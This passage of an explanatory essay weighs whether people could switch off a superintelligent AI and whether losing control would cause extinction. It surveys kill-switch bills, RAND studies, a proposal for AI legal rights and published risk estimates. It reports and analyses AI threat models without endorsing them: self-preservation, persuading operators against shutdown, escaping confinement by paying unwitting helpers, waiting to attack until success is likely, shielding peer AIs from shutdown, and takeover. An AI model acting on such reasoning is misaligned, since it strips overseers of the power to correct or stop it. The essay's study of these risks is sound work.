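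An AI could also influence the decision directly, and Hinton predicts that AI systems would talk people out of switching them off. An AI wouldn't have to break into any computer system if it could convince its operators that the danger was smaller, or the harm from a shutdown greater, than they had thought. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated that AI may eventually be capable of "superhuman persuasion". Keeping the AI on a computer with no network connection wouldn't remove this danger because, as Bengio notes, people would still have to communicate with the AI to use it, and it could influence them.

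Letting any one overseer order a shutdown would help. Suppose five people oversee an AI that has an 80% chance of persuading any one of them to leave it on. If all five must agree to a shutdown, the AI has to persuade only one of them and will almost certainly succeed. If any one of them can order a shutdown, the AI has to persuade all five, and its chance of success falls to about 33% if they decide independently. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figure would be higher, but the rule would still make a large difference. It would also cause more unnecessary shutdowns, which few companies would want.

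### The case for the off switch

The best reason for confidence that people could switch off a superintelligent AI is that AI depends on a lot of physical equipment. Chips wear out, and replacing them takes factories, mines, shipping and many thousands of skilled workers, all of which people control at present. An AI that escaped from its developer's computers would have to find other computers powerful enough to run it, and their owners might notice. Even an AI with no concern for people would have a practical reason not to disrupt the industries that kept it running.

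This protection could weaken. Computers tend to get cheaper and AI models more efficient, so a model that needs a large data centre today may need far less equipment in a few years. An AI could also pay people to maintain its machines. Bengio suggests that criminal gangs would carry out well-paid work without knowing that an AI was paying them. If robots took over more of the physical work, the AI would depend less on people's cooperation.

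Another reason for confidence is that AI systems have been improving in steps, so the first ones to attempt an escape may be too weak to succeed. A failed attempt would warn people and give them time to improve their defences. The Hugging Face break-in was a warning of this kind, and legislators responded within days. But people would have to notice the attempt, and a system that could judge its own chances might wait until it was likely to succeed.

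Defenders could also use AI. Bengio agrees that many safe AI systems of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one, and suggests that an international organisation might build a safe superhuman AI to do so. But people would need to know how to make such an AI safe before they could rely on it, and a sudden jump in capability could leave the rogue system far ahead of the others. The defending AI would also have to agree to shut down another AI, and the experiments on peer preservation give some reason to doubt that it always would.

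Some researchers hope to stop a superintelligence when it tries to do harm, even if nobody can confine it or switch it off. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* describes a paper from RAND, an American research institute, that is optimistic about designing practical safeguards to protect critical infrastructure from such an AI. If these safeguards worked, they would also protect people from an AI that obeyed a criminal or a hostile government. But defenders would have to protect many systems, and a single weakness in any of them might be enough for the AI to do harm.

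### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers what governments could do if all of this failed. It assumes that a rogue AI has already spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three extreme measures that could in principle work quickly and without international agreement. All three might not work, and each carries a serious risk of collateral damage.

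One option is to release a specialised AI to hunt down the rogue AI. This would do the least immediate damage if it worked. But according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, which summarises Vermeer's analysis, the rogue AI might turn the specialised AI to its own advantage, and the consequences could be unpredictable.

Governments could instead try to shut down large parts of the internet, for example by interfering with the protocols that separate networks use to exchange information. But engineers built the internet with many cables and alternative routes so it would survive damage, and 112.ua reports that disconnecting it might be practically impossible. Even a partial shutdown could interrupt payments, medical services and food deliveries. It would also cut communications among the people responding to the emergency, and it wouldn't destroy the copies of the AI already running on disconnected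 machines.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. In 1962, an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would probably also disable hospitals and water systems, and another nuclear power might mistake the launch for an attack.

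These measures are hard to justify unless the danger is nearly certain. If a measure has only a probability *w* of working, it is worth using only if *p* × *w* × *L* > *K*. Suppose an electromagnetic pulse would do half as much harm as the AI and had a 60% chance of stopping it. The pulse would then be worthwhile only if a government was more than 83% sure of the catastrophe. If the chance of success were 50% or less, the pulse would never be worthwhile.

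It might be hard to be that certain in an emergency. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack. A government that mistook a rogue AI for a foreign state might retaliate against that state and lose the cooperation it needed to shut the AI down.

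Vermeer's study shows that people would have only very poor options once an AI had escaped and spread, which is a strong reason to act sooner. Because the study assumes the escape has already happened, it doesn't show that ordinary shutdown would fail.

### The kill switch dispute in the US Senate

On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the US Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill would require companies selling advanced AI models in the United States to build in a kill switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy said the companies, not the government, would be responsible for using it. He warned that, in the worst case, an AI able to improve itself might escape effective human control.

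Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing an open-ended requirement, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy said another study would only cause delay. Paul's objection was mainly about which systems the law would cover, and a narrower definition could address much of it.

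Hinton raised a different doubt, telling CNN that week that a kill switch won't hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). That is a reason not to treat the switch as a permanent solution, but not necessarily a reason to oppose Kennedy's bill, because a switch that works for some years could still prevent serious accidents.

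The News International also reported that Altman said OpenAI was developing automatic shut-off systems. Such systems could react faster than people, and an AI couldn't talk its way past them. But someone would have to define dangerous behaviour in advance. A rule that was too strict would keep interrupting useful work, which might tempt operators to disable the system, while one that was too lax would miss dangers nobody had foreseen. The AI would also have to have no way of changing the mechanism.

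Congress had made little progress on federal AI standards as of 19 November, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Kennedy's bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, though he could introduce it again.

A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government more power by letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Companies that offer these systems to others are covered only if they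 earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill covers systems that companies offer to outside customers, and it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. It also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which may be reasonable for today's systems but would be far too long for one that was growing rapidly.

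### How far ahead of people is the AI?

People can still switch off today's systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems couldn't escape human control, and none of the incidents since then has included a lasting escape. Giella reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates dismissed the kill switch debate on similar grounds, saying that AI systems can't yet take over computers by themselves and keep people from shutting them down. Gates wants governments to require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism, but each is of limited use without the other, because people need monitoring to know when to act and a shutdown mechanism to be able to act.

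If an AI were somewhat more capable than people, the outcome would depend heavily on how well people had prepared. They would start with control of the electricity, the chips and most of the other AI systems, and the AI would make mistakes. They would have a good chance of switching it off if they had secured the weights, kept track of every copy, and made sure that hospitals and banks could manage without it for a while. But the third claim requires only one successful attempt, and there could be many attempts. If each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 63%. People could reduce the risk by fixing the weakness that each failed attempt revealed, as long as they noticed these attempts and improved their defences faster than the AI improved.

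It would be unwise to rely on an off switch for an AI far more intelligent than people once it was in wide use. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict which move will lose the game but can be fairly sure of losing. The comparison isn't exact, because chess players start with equal pieces, while people would start with control of everything the AI needed to run. However intelligent a program is, it can't run on a computer without power. But this advantage would last only while people knew where the AI was running and were willing to turn those machines off. The best time to use the switch would therefore be during training and early testing, even though there might be only slight evidence of danger then and the developers would have just spent a fortune on the system.

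## Would losing control of an AI lead to human extinction?

An AI that nobody could switch off wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. It would need both a reason and the means to kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that not everyone who warns of "doom" means extinction.

An AI might have a reason to kill people if they threatened it, stood in the way of its goal, or used something it wanted. People would pose little threat once they were powerless, but they could keep using resources the AI wanted long afterwards.

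### People as a threat

Bengio's argument follows from the one about resisting shutdown. If an AI aims to keep running, the people who could switch it off are a danger to it, and it could remove that danger by controlling or getting rid of them. Killing everyone would defeat that aim while the AI still needed people to run power stations and chip factories. But Bengio argues that an AI able to do its physical work with robots would theoretically have "a clear incentive to get rid of humanity altogether".

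The threat people pose to an AI is a better reason to disarm them than to kill them. Once people couldn't reach the machines, killing people would make the AI only slightly safer. Survivors might still try to regain control or build a rival AI, and guarding eight billion people indefinitely would take some effort. But an overwhelmingly powerful AI would have little to fear from them. The argument that an AI would kill people because they threaten it is therefore strongest for an AI that could defeat them but couldn't be sure of keeping them defeated.

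### People as an obstacle

In his September 2026 interview with The Atlantic, Hinton imagined an AI tasked with reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way to do this was to get rid of people. But, as Ma reports, Hinton thinks a "really smart" AI would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and probably didn't intend it to kill them.

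The correction makes the example much less convincing. It is hard to imagine an AI capable enough to kill everyone but unable to understand a short instruction, and today's language models can already explain what the instruction means. The remaining danger is an AI that understands what people meant but pursues a different goal it learned in training. Better understanding wouldn't change that goal, just as greater skill didn't change the goal of the agent that walked past the coin.

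An AI could also harm people as a side effect. If it ran a vast industry for some purpose of its own, it might pollute the air or water because clean production was slower. People have driven many other species to extinction in much this way, mostly by clearing their habitats.

### Competition for resources

In *Human Compatible*, Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but what happens to them now depends on what people decide to do. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), similarly summarizes the argument by saying that chimpanzees ought to be wary of people for the same reason that people ought to be wary of more capable machines.

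People mostly don't hate gorillas, but they want their habitat for farms and mines, and both species of gorilla are now critically endangered. An AI with ambitious goals might similarly seek the land, energy and materials that people need to live. It would have no natural stopping point if more resources always made its goal a little easier to achieve.

But gorillas are better evidence for loss of control than for extinction. They still exist, and the number of mountain gorillas has grown in recent decades because some people work hard to protect them. If an AI cared about people even slightly, it might keep some of them alive, especially once it had plenty of resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave that share to people and lose almost nothing. However, it would probably need the Earth's resources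 before it could spread that far, and an AI that didn't care about people at all wouldn't give up even that small share.

### Taking control in order to help

Hinton's benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, which he expects to happen often. Such a takeover needs no hostility or competition, so it requires fewer assumptions than any route to extinction, and people might cooperate with it. Nielsen points out that people have already handed important decisions to machines. Trading algorithms, for example, contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which Nielsen says markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Prices soon recovered, and regulators were able to introduce new limits on trading because they were still in charge of the markets. They would not be in charge after a permanent loss of control.

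### Could peace be the better choice for an AI?

Countries with conflicting aims usually manage to live together, so perhaps people and AI systems could too. Bengio replies that deals hold only when neither side can be confident enough of defeating the other, and that people might not have this protection against a superintelligence. He compares the possible result to the European conquest of the Americas, which was catastrophic for the side with far weaker technology.

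*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, is more hopeful. They imagine a war between people and AI that would destroy 20% of the world's resources and that each side would have a 50% chance of winning. Each side could expect to end up with 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the resources, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%. The first row of the table shows their example, and the other rows apply the same calculation to stronger AIs.

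| AI's chance of winning | Share of resources the war would destroy | AI's expected share from war | Most that people could keep in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 5% | 94% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Bengio's claim is therefore a little too strong. Some deal is better for both sides than fighting until the AI is certain to win without losing anything. But people's share shrinks as the AI becomes stronger, and an AI that is still gaining power could break the deal later and demand better terms.

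Salib and Goldstein think the present law makes war between humans and AIs more likely. An AI is its owner's property, and a company would prefer to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. A capable AI could foresee this. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which "attacking" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (5,000 instead of 3,000, or 1,000 instead of nothing), so both attack, though both would be better off at peace.

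Salib and Goldstein find that a legal right not to be shut down would be an unreliable remedy. In their model, the right could prevent conflict. An AI that obeyed people would get a payoff of 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people would get 3,500 from its work, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would no longer be enough to satisfy both sides. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right when it became burdensome, and the AI would know this.

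They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. No court could enforce a promise not to overthrow the courts, but courts could enforce these small bargains.

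### How long would an AI keep trading?

Salib and Goldstein don't account for an AI valuing later trades less than earlier ones, and say that doing so would generally just mean that peace required more trades. But if each trade were worth 0.06% less than the one before, the total value of the trades would never exceed 5,000, however long the trading continued. A patient AI making millions of trades might still prefer peace, but that depends on numbers nobody knows. Even in their hopeful version of the game, a side that expects an attack does better to attack than to wait.

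People would also need something to sell. An AI that was better than people at everything could still gain by hiring them. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour from research and could repair a server in an hour, while a person would take ten hours and charge $200 for the job. The AI saves $800 by hiring the person. But if it could run another copy of itself to do the repair for less than $200, it wouldn't need the person. Salib and Goldstein also accept that if energy were scarce, keeping people alive might cost an AI more than their work was worth.

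As evidence that trade encourages peace, Salib and Goldstein note that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings are about people, who need one another and have broadly similar abilities. European settlers and Indigenous Americans also traded extensively, but this didn't protect the weaker side. Salib and Goldstein concede that an almost all-powerful AI would have no reason to trade. If the first AI systems that people considered for rights were that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way."

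Bengio opposes giving AI systems rights. "Eventually giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down," he told The Guardian (Landymore, *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*). He worries that people will make bad decisions because AI systems seem conscious to them, and asks whether we would grant hostile aliens citizenship or defend our lives against them.

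Salib and Goldstein's proposal doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, but the objection about shutdown still applies. An AI that could sue anyone who deliberately destroyed it would be harder to switch off when there is only slight evidence of danger, which may be the best time to do it. Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on buying weapons or on improving itself without human oversight. They also expect that people would withdraw the rights after a frightening incident. By then, though, the AI might have money, lawyers and many customers who depend on it. Rights look more useful for dealing with an AI that people can no longer easily switch off than with one they still can.

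### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer, who examined the last resorts against a rogue AI, also led a 2025 RAND study of whether AI could kill everyone, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by considering nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a disaster that left survivors able to rebuild.

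Extinction is a very demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. People live in almost every environment on Earth, and some communities would isolate themselves once they learned of the danger. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly article, similarly states that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all these environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

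Vermeer's team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. They couldn't rule it out through disease. They concluded that extreme, deliberate heating of the planet could in principle kill everyone, though The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that they were unsure how AI would contribute. Overall, they judged extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible, and said that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to meet four conditions:

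- It would have to have the objective of causing extinction.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people well enough to get their help and avoid discovery.
- It would have to keep running without people to maintain it.

These conditions are more reassuring about AI in general than about an AI that has already escaped human control. An escaped AI would probably be good at deceiving people and might control many physical systems, so it would already meet much of the second and third conditions. It would still need a reason to kill everyone and a way to keep operating without people. The reason could be a subgoal, such as removing a threat, so the AI wouldn't have to value extinction for its own sake.

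The finding that extinction couldn't happen by accident applies only to the three kinds of disaster the team studied. It doesn't rule out a slow decline in which machines took over the land and energy that people needed, as people have taken land from gorillas. The Sociable quotes the study's warning that survivors of a collapse would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe".

### Taking control without killing everyone

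*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, criticises RAND for looking only at familiar dangers, since a superintelligence might find others. That is possible, but nobody can estimate how well an unknown method would work. Its stronger objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered when German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants.

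The ratio makes conquest look too easy, because the German army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days. But an AI could still take control by convincing people that resistance was hopeless, or by deceiving them so well that they didn't try to resist. The Dutch regained their freedom after five years because other countries defeated Germany, whereas humanity would have no outside ally.

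The Observatory adds that once an AI was in control, it could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. One reader objected that controlling people doesn't make them easier to kill with a particular weapon. The reply was that whoever controls a population can order some people to kill the others. An AI in control could also wait until it had robots to replace its human maintainers, which would meet another of RAND's conditions. But if it had attacked people because they were a threat, it would have less reason to kill them after winning.

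### Dangerous knowledge

Nielsen thinks this debate puts too much emphasis on whether an AI goes rogue. He is more concerned about the power a superintelligence would give to whoever used it, whether a person or the machine itself. A superintelligence might discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such technologies can be discovered. Nielsen says we don't yet know of any.

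Useful and dangerous knowledge are hard to separate. Quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller particles, made much of modern medicine and electronics possible but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. People can also misjudge what they have built. The designers of an American thermonuclear bomb tested in 1954 expected a 6-megaton explosion and got 15 megatons, as Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026).

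Some people would use a recipe for ruin if they had one. In the 1990s, the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 people, tried to start an apocalypse. Nielsen says their attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than they wanted. They lacked the skill to do more, and a superintelligence could supply it.

If Nielsen is right, a perfect off switch wouldn't be enough, because the person holding it might be the one causing harm. He also warns that making AI more obedient could increase the danger by helping companies develop and sell more powerful systems. One reader replied that developers could train an AI not to create technologies that human institutions can't handle. This would help only if every developer of a sufficiently powerful AI did it. The same reader pointed out that an AI in control of ordinary robots and infrastructure could cut off people's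 food and water without inventing anything, so preventing dangerous discoveries wouldn't be enough either.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that people will deal with each danger as it appears, as they did when they banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He expects this to work for a while, but doubts that institutions could keep up if AI greatly sped up discovery. His argument adds a danger to the ones Hinton and Bengio describe, but has little bearing on whether an AI would resist shutdown.

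### Why extinction is the hardest outcome to reach

A permanent escape would already be a loss of control, but catastrophe and extinction are further harms. An AI could cause a catastrophe without winning, because a failed takeover attempt could kill millions of people, and so could desperate measures to stop it. Extinction would require the AI to succeed and then keep killing until nobody was left, or to make the Earth uninhabitable.

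History also provides less evidence for extinction than for loss of control or mass death. Many peoples have lost control of their future through conquest, and the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in a few years. Nothing has killed all of humanity, but this is only modest reassurance, because no one would be alive to notice if something had. Neanderthals, a closely related human species, disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe and Asia, though researchers still disagree about how much violence, competition and a changing climate each contributed.

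The value of p₄, the probability of disaster if an AI succeeds in resisting shutdown, therefore depends on what counts as a disaster. It could be close to 100% for a lasting loss of control over a superintelligence and much lower for extinction. Two people who expect the AI to do the same things might put p₄ at 90% and 10% because one means loss of control and the other means extinction.

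## How likely is it, and can such numbers be trusted?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, or do something comparably bad, range from zero to 99.9%. These estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Some mean extinction within ten years, while others mean any permanent loss of control, however long it takes. But people who answer the same question at the same time can also disagree by a factor of 100 or more.

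### Three sets of guesses

The poll in Bengio's FAQ helps to explain how this happens. Its formula is

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

As before, A stands for affordable superhuman AI within ten years, B for someone deliberately misusing it, C for someone making it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and D for existing defences holding. The table's first row repeats the earlier example, and the other two show how a more worried person and a more sceptical person might answer.

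| | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(D) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 50% | 20% | 30% | 80% | 4.4% |
| Worried | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Sceptical | 10% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 0.05% |

The worried person's total is nearly 700 times the sceptic's, though neither gave an extreme answer to any question. Their estimates differ by a factor of 9 for A, about 7.7 for the chance that B or C happens, and 10 for the chance that the defences fail, and these factors multiply. Small changes near certainty also have a large effect: raising P(D) from 95% to 99% cuts the risk to a fifth, because the chance that the defences fail drops from 5% to 1%.

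B and C also depend on how many people have access to the technology, because each concerns whether anyone on Earth will do something dangerous. Suppose 1,000 organisations have a superhuman AI and each has a 0.05% chance of giving it disastrous instructions. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 39%, compared with 0.05% if only one organisation had the AI. Bengio notes that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much.

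Bengio advises people who are unsure of their answers to calculate the final product for a range of values and average the results. If the three rows of the table are equally plausible, that average is 12.7%. Averaging each column first and then applying the formula gives only 5.8%. The lower figure is wrong because it doesn't account for the fact that worrying answers tend to go together. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful soon will usually also expect it to get past more defences.

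### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2021 report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It leaves out deliberate misuse and considers only AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, so it is closer than Bengio's formula to the argument about shutdown. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

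- By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI agents that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
- People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- It will be much harder to build agents that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the agents in use will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
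- This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Some critics think that long chains like this make the total too low. Almost any prediction looks unlikely if you divide it into enough steps. A person who gives each of ten steps an 80% chance ends up at 11%, and few people feel comfortable writing down 99% even when they should. Readers can also easily forget what the earlier steps imply. The estimate for the fifth premise assumes that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, which would suggest that the usual safeguards weren't working. And a chain describes only one route to disaster, so any other routes add to the risk.

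But a chain can also make the total too high if it leaves out a step at which people would have noticed the danger and intervened. The total can also be too high if sceptics raise their estimates to seem open-minded. One who thinks two of the steps deserve 0.1% each, but writes down 10% for each, will overstate the product by a factor of 10,000.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates objected to the way people average such estimates. When the guesses for each step span several orders of magnitude, a few combinations of high guesses raise the average of the product. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, with the true risk more likely than not below 3%. The 1.6% figure depends on using a geometric mean, which gives high values less influence. The three totals in the table above have a geometric mean of 1.9% and an ordinary average of 12.7%.

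The ordinary average is usually the right one to use when making a decision. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% faces an overall risk of about 10%, just as they would if a coin toss decided which of the two risks they faced. Bates's way of presenting the result is useful for deciding what to investigate. If most of the danger comes from a minority of the possibilities, finding out whether one of those is true is very valuable.

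### What AI researchers answered

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts carried out the largest survey on the question, among 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Half of them said 5% or less, and a minority who gave much higher figures pulled up the mean. The question had no time limit and covered every way AI might cause such an outcome, including misuse.

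Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, asked other respondents a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice as high as for the broader question. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, because every case of it is also a case of the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but adding a few words about losing control apparently doubled the typical answer.

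The choice of summary also matters. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that the lower figure is for a question that assumed the development of AI able to outperform people at every task. The typical researcher put the chance of disaster at 5%, so campaigners and their opponents can both describe the results truthfully while giving different impressions of the risk.

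Many of these researchers may never have looked closely at the argument. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis behind Hinton's and Bengio's prediction. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Understanding the argument may make people worry more, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations.

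Newer surveys have produced higher figures, but from much less representative groups. When researchers put a slightly reworded version of the question to the audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, the average answer before the event was 50.5%. Few people attend talks about human extinction, so the result mainly reflects who came. The new wording and the considerable progress in AI since 2023 may also have affected the answers.

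In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported answers from AI models. The researchers gave 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and asked for a probability, a range and a short explanation. Language models learn from what people write, including articles about these surveys, and their developers train them on how to discuss sensitive subjects. The models' answers are therefore weak evidence about the risk, but they indicate what many people will hear when they ask a chatbot about it.

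### Forecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do better than a survey with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over several months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars, discussed the risks and tried to change one another's minds. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were:

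| | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Discussion barely reduced the gap, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broad differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

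Superforecasters' skill is a reason to prefer their figure, since good generalists often predict events in a field better than its experts do. But AI has advanced faster than the superforecasters expected. They gave about a 2% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave about 9%. An AI did so in July 2025. This is evidence that the superforecasters set P(A) in Bengio's formula too low, but it has little bearing on whether they were right about misalignment or defences.

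*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the mean estimate on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of this, the same as the AI experts' median in the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate was higher, at about one in six for all causes, including about 10 percentage points from AI. But Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which he defines to include permanent disasters that leave survivors.

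### What individuals mean by their numbers

Individual estimates attract more attention than surveys and are harder to compare. Several appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects responses from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, and two other researchers. The table adds older figures from *An International Agreement* and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), along with Hinton's estimate as Constantin (2026) describes it in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Jensen Huang's estimate, which Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, is 0%.

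| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Disaster "on the scale of human civilization" | None stated |
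| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | The coming decades |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | "Doom", without a definition | None stated |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | 0% | AI "doomsday" | None stated |

Hinton's and Hubinger's figures are similar, but Hubinger's covers a shorter period. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year, while 10% over thirty years would be about 0.35%. The superforecasters' median would be roughly 0.005% a year, about a 200th of Hubinger's minimum. Assuming a constant yearly risk isn't realistic, since few people expect AI to be as dangerous this year as in 2050, but it puts the numbers on the same scale.

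Estimates cover different outcomes as well as different periods. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Many lists of "doom" estimates include this figure. In the same post, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%. A list that quotes only the 46% figure makes Christiano seem about four times as worried about death from an AI takeover as the post suggests.

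Writers describe even Hinton's figure differently. Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, but *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as the chance of societal collapse, which people could survive. Hinton has also shortened his timeline. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, he said the danger had once seemed 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to *“AI教父”辛顿*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). In the same interview, he called 10% a reasonable estimate and 1% a silly one, but added that nobody knows how to work out the right number.

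### Huang's objection

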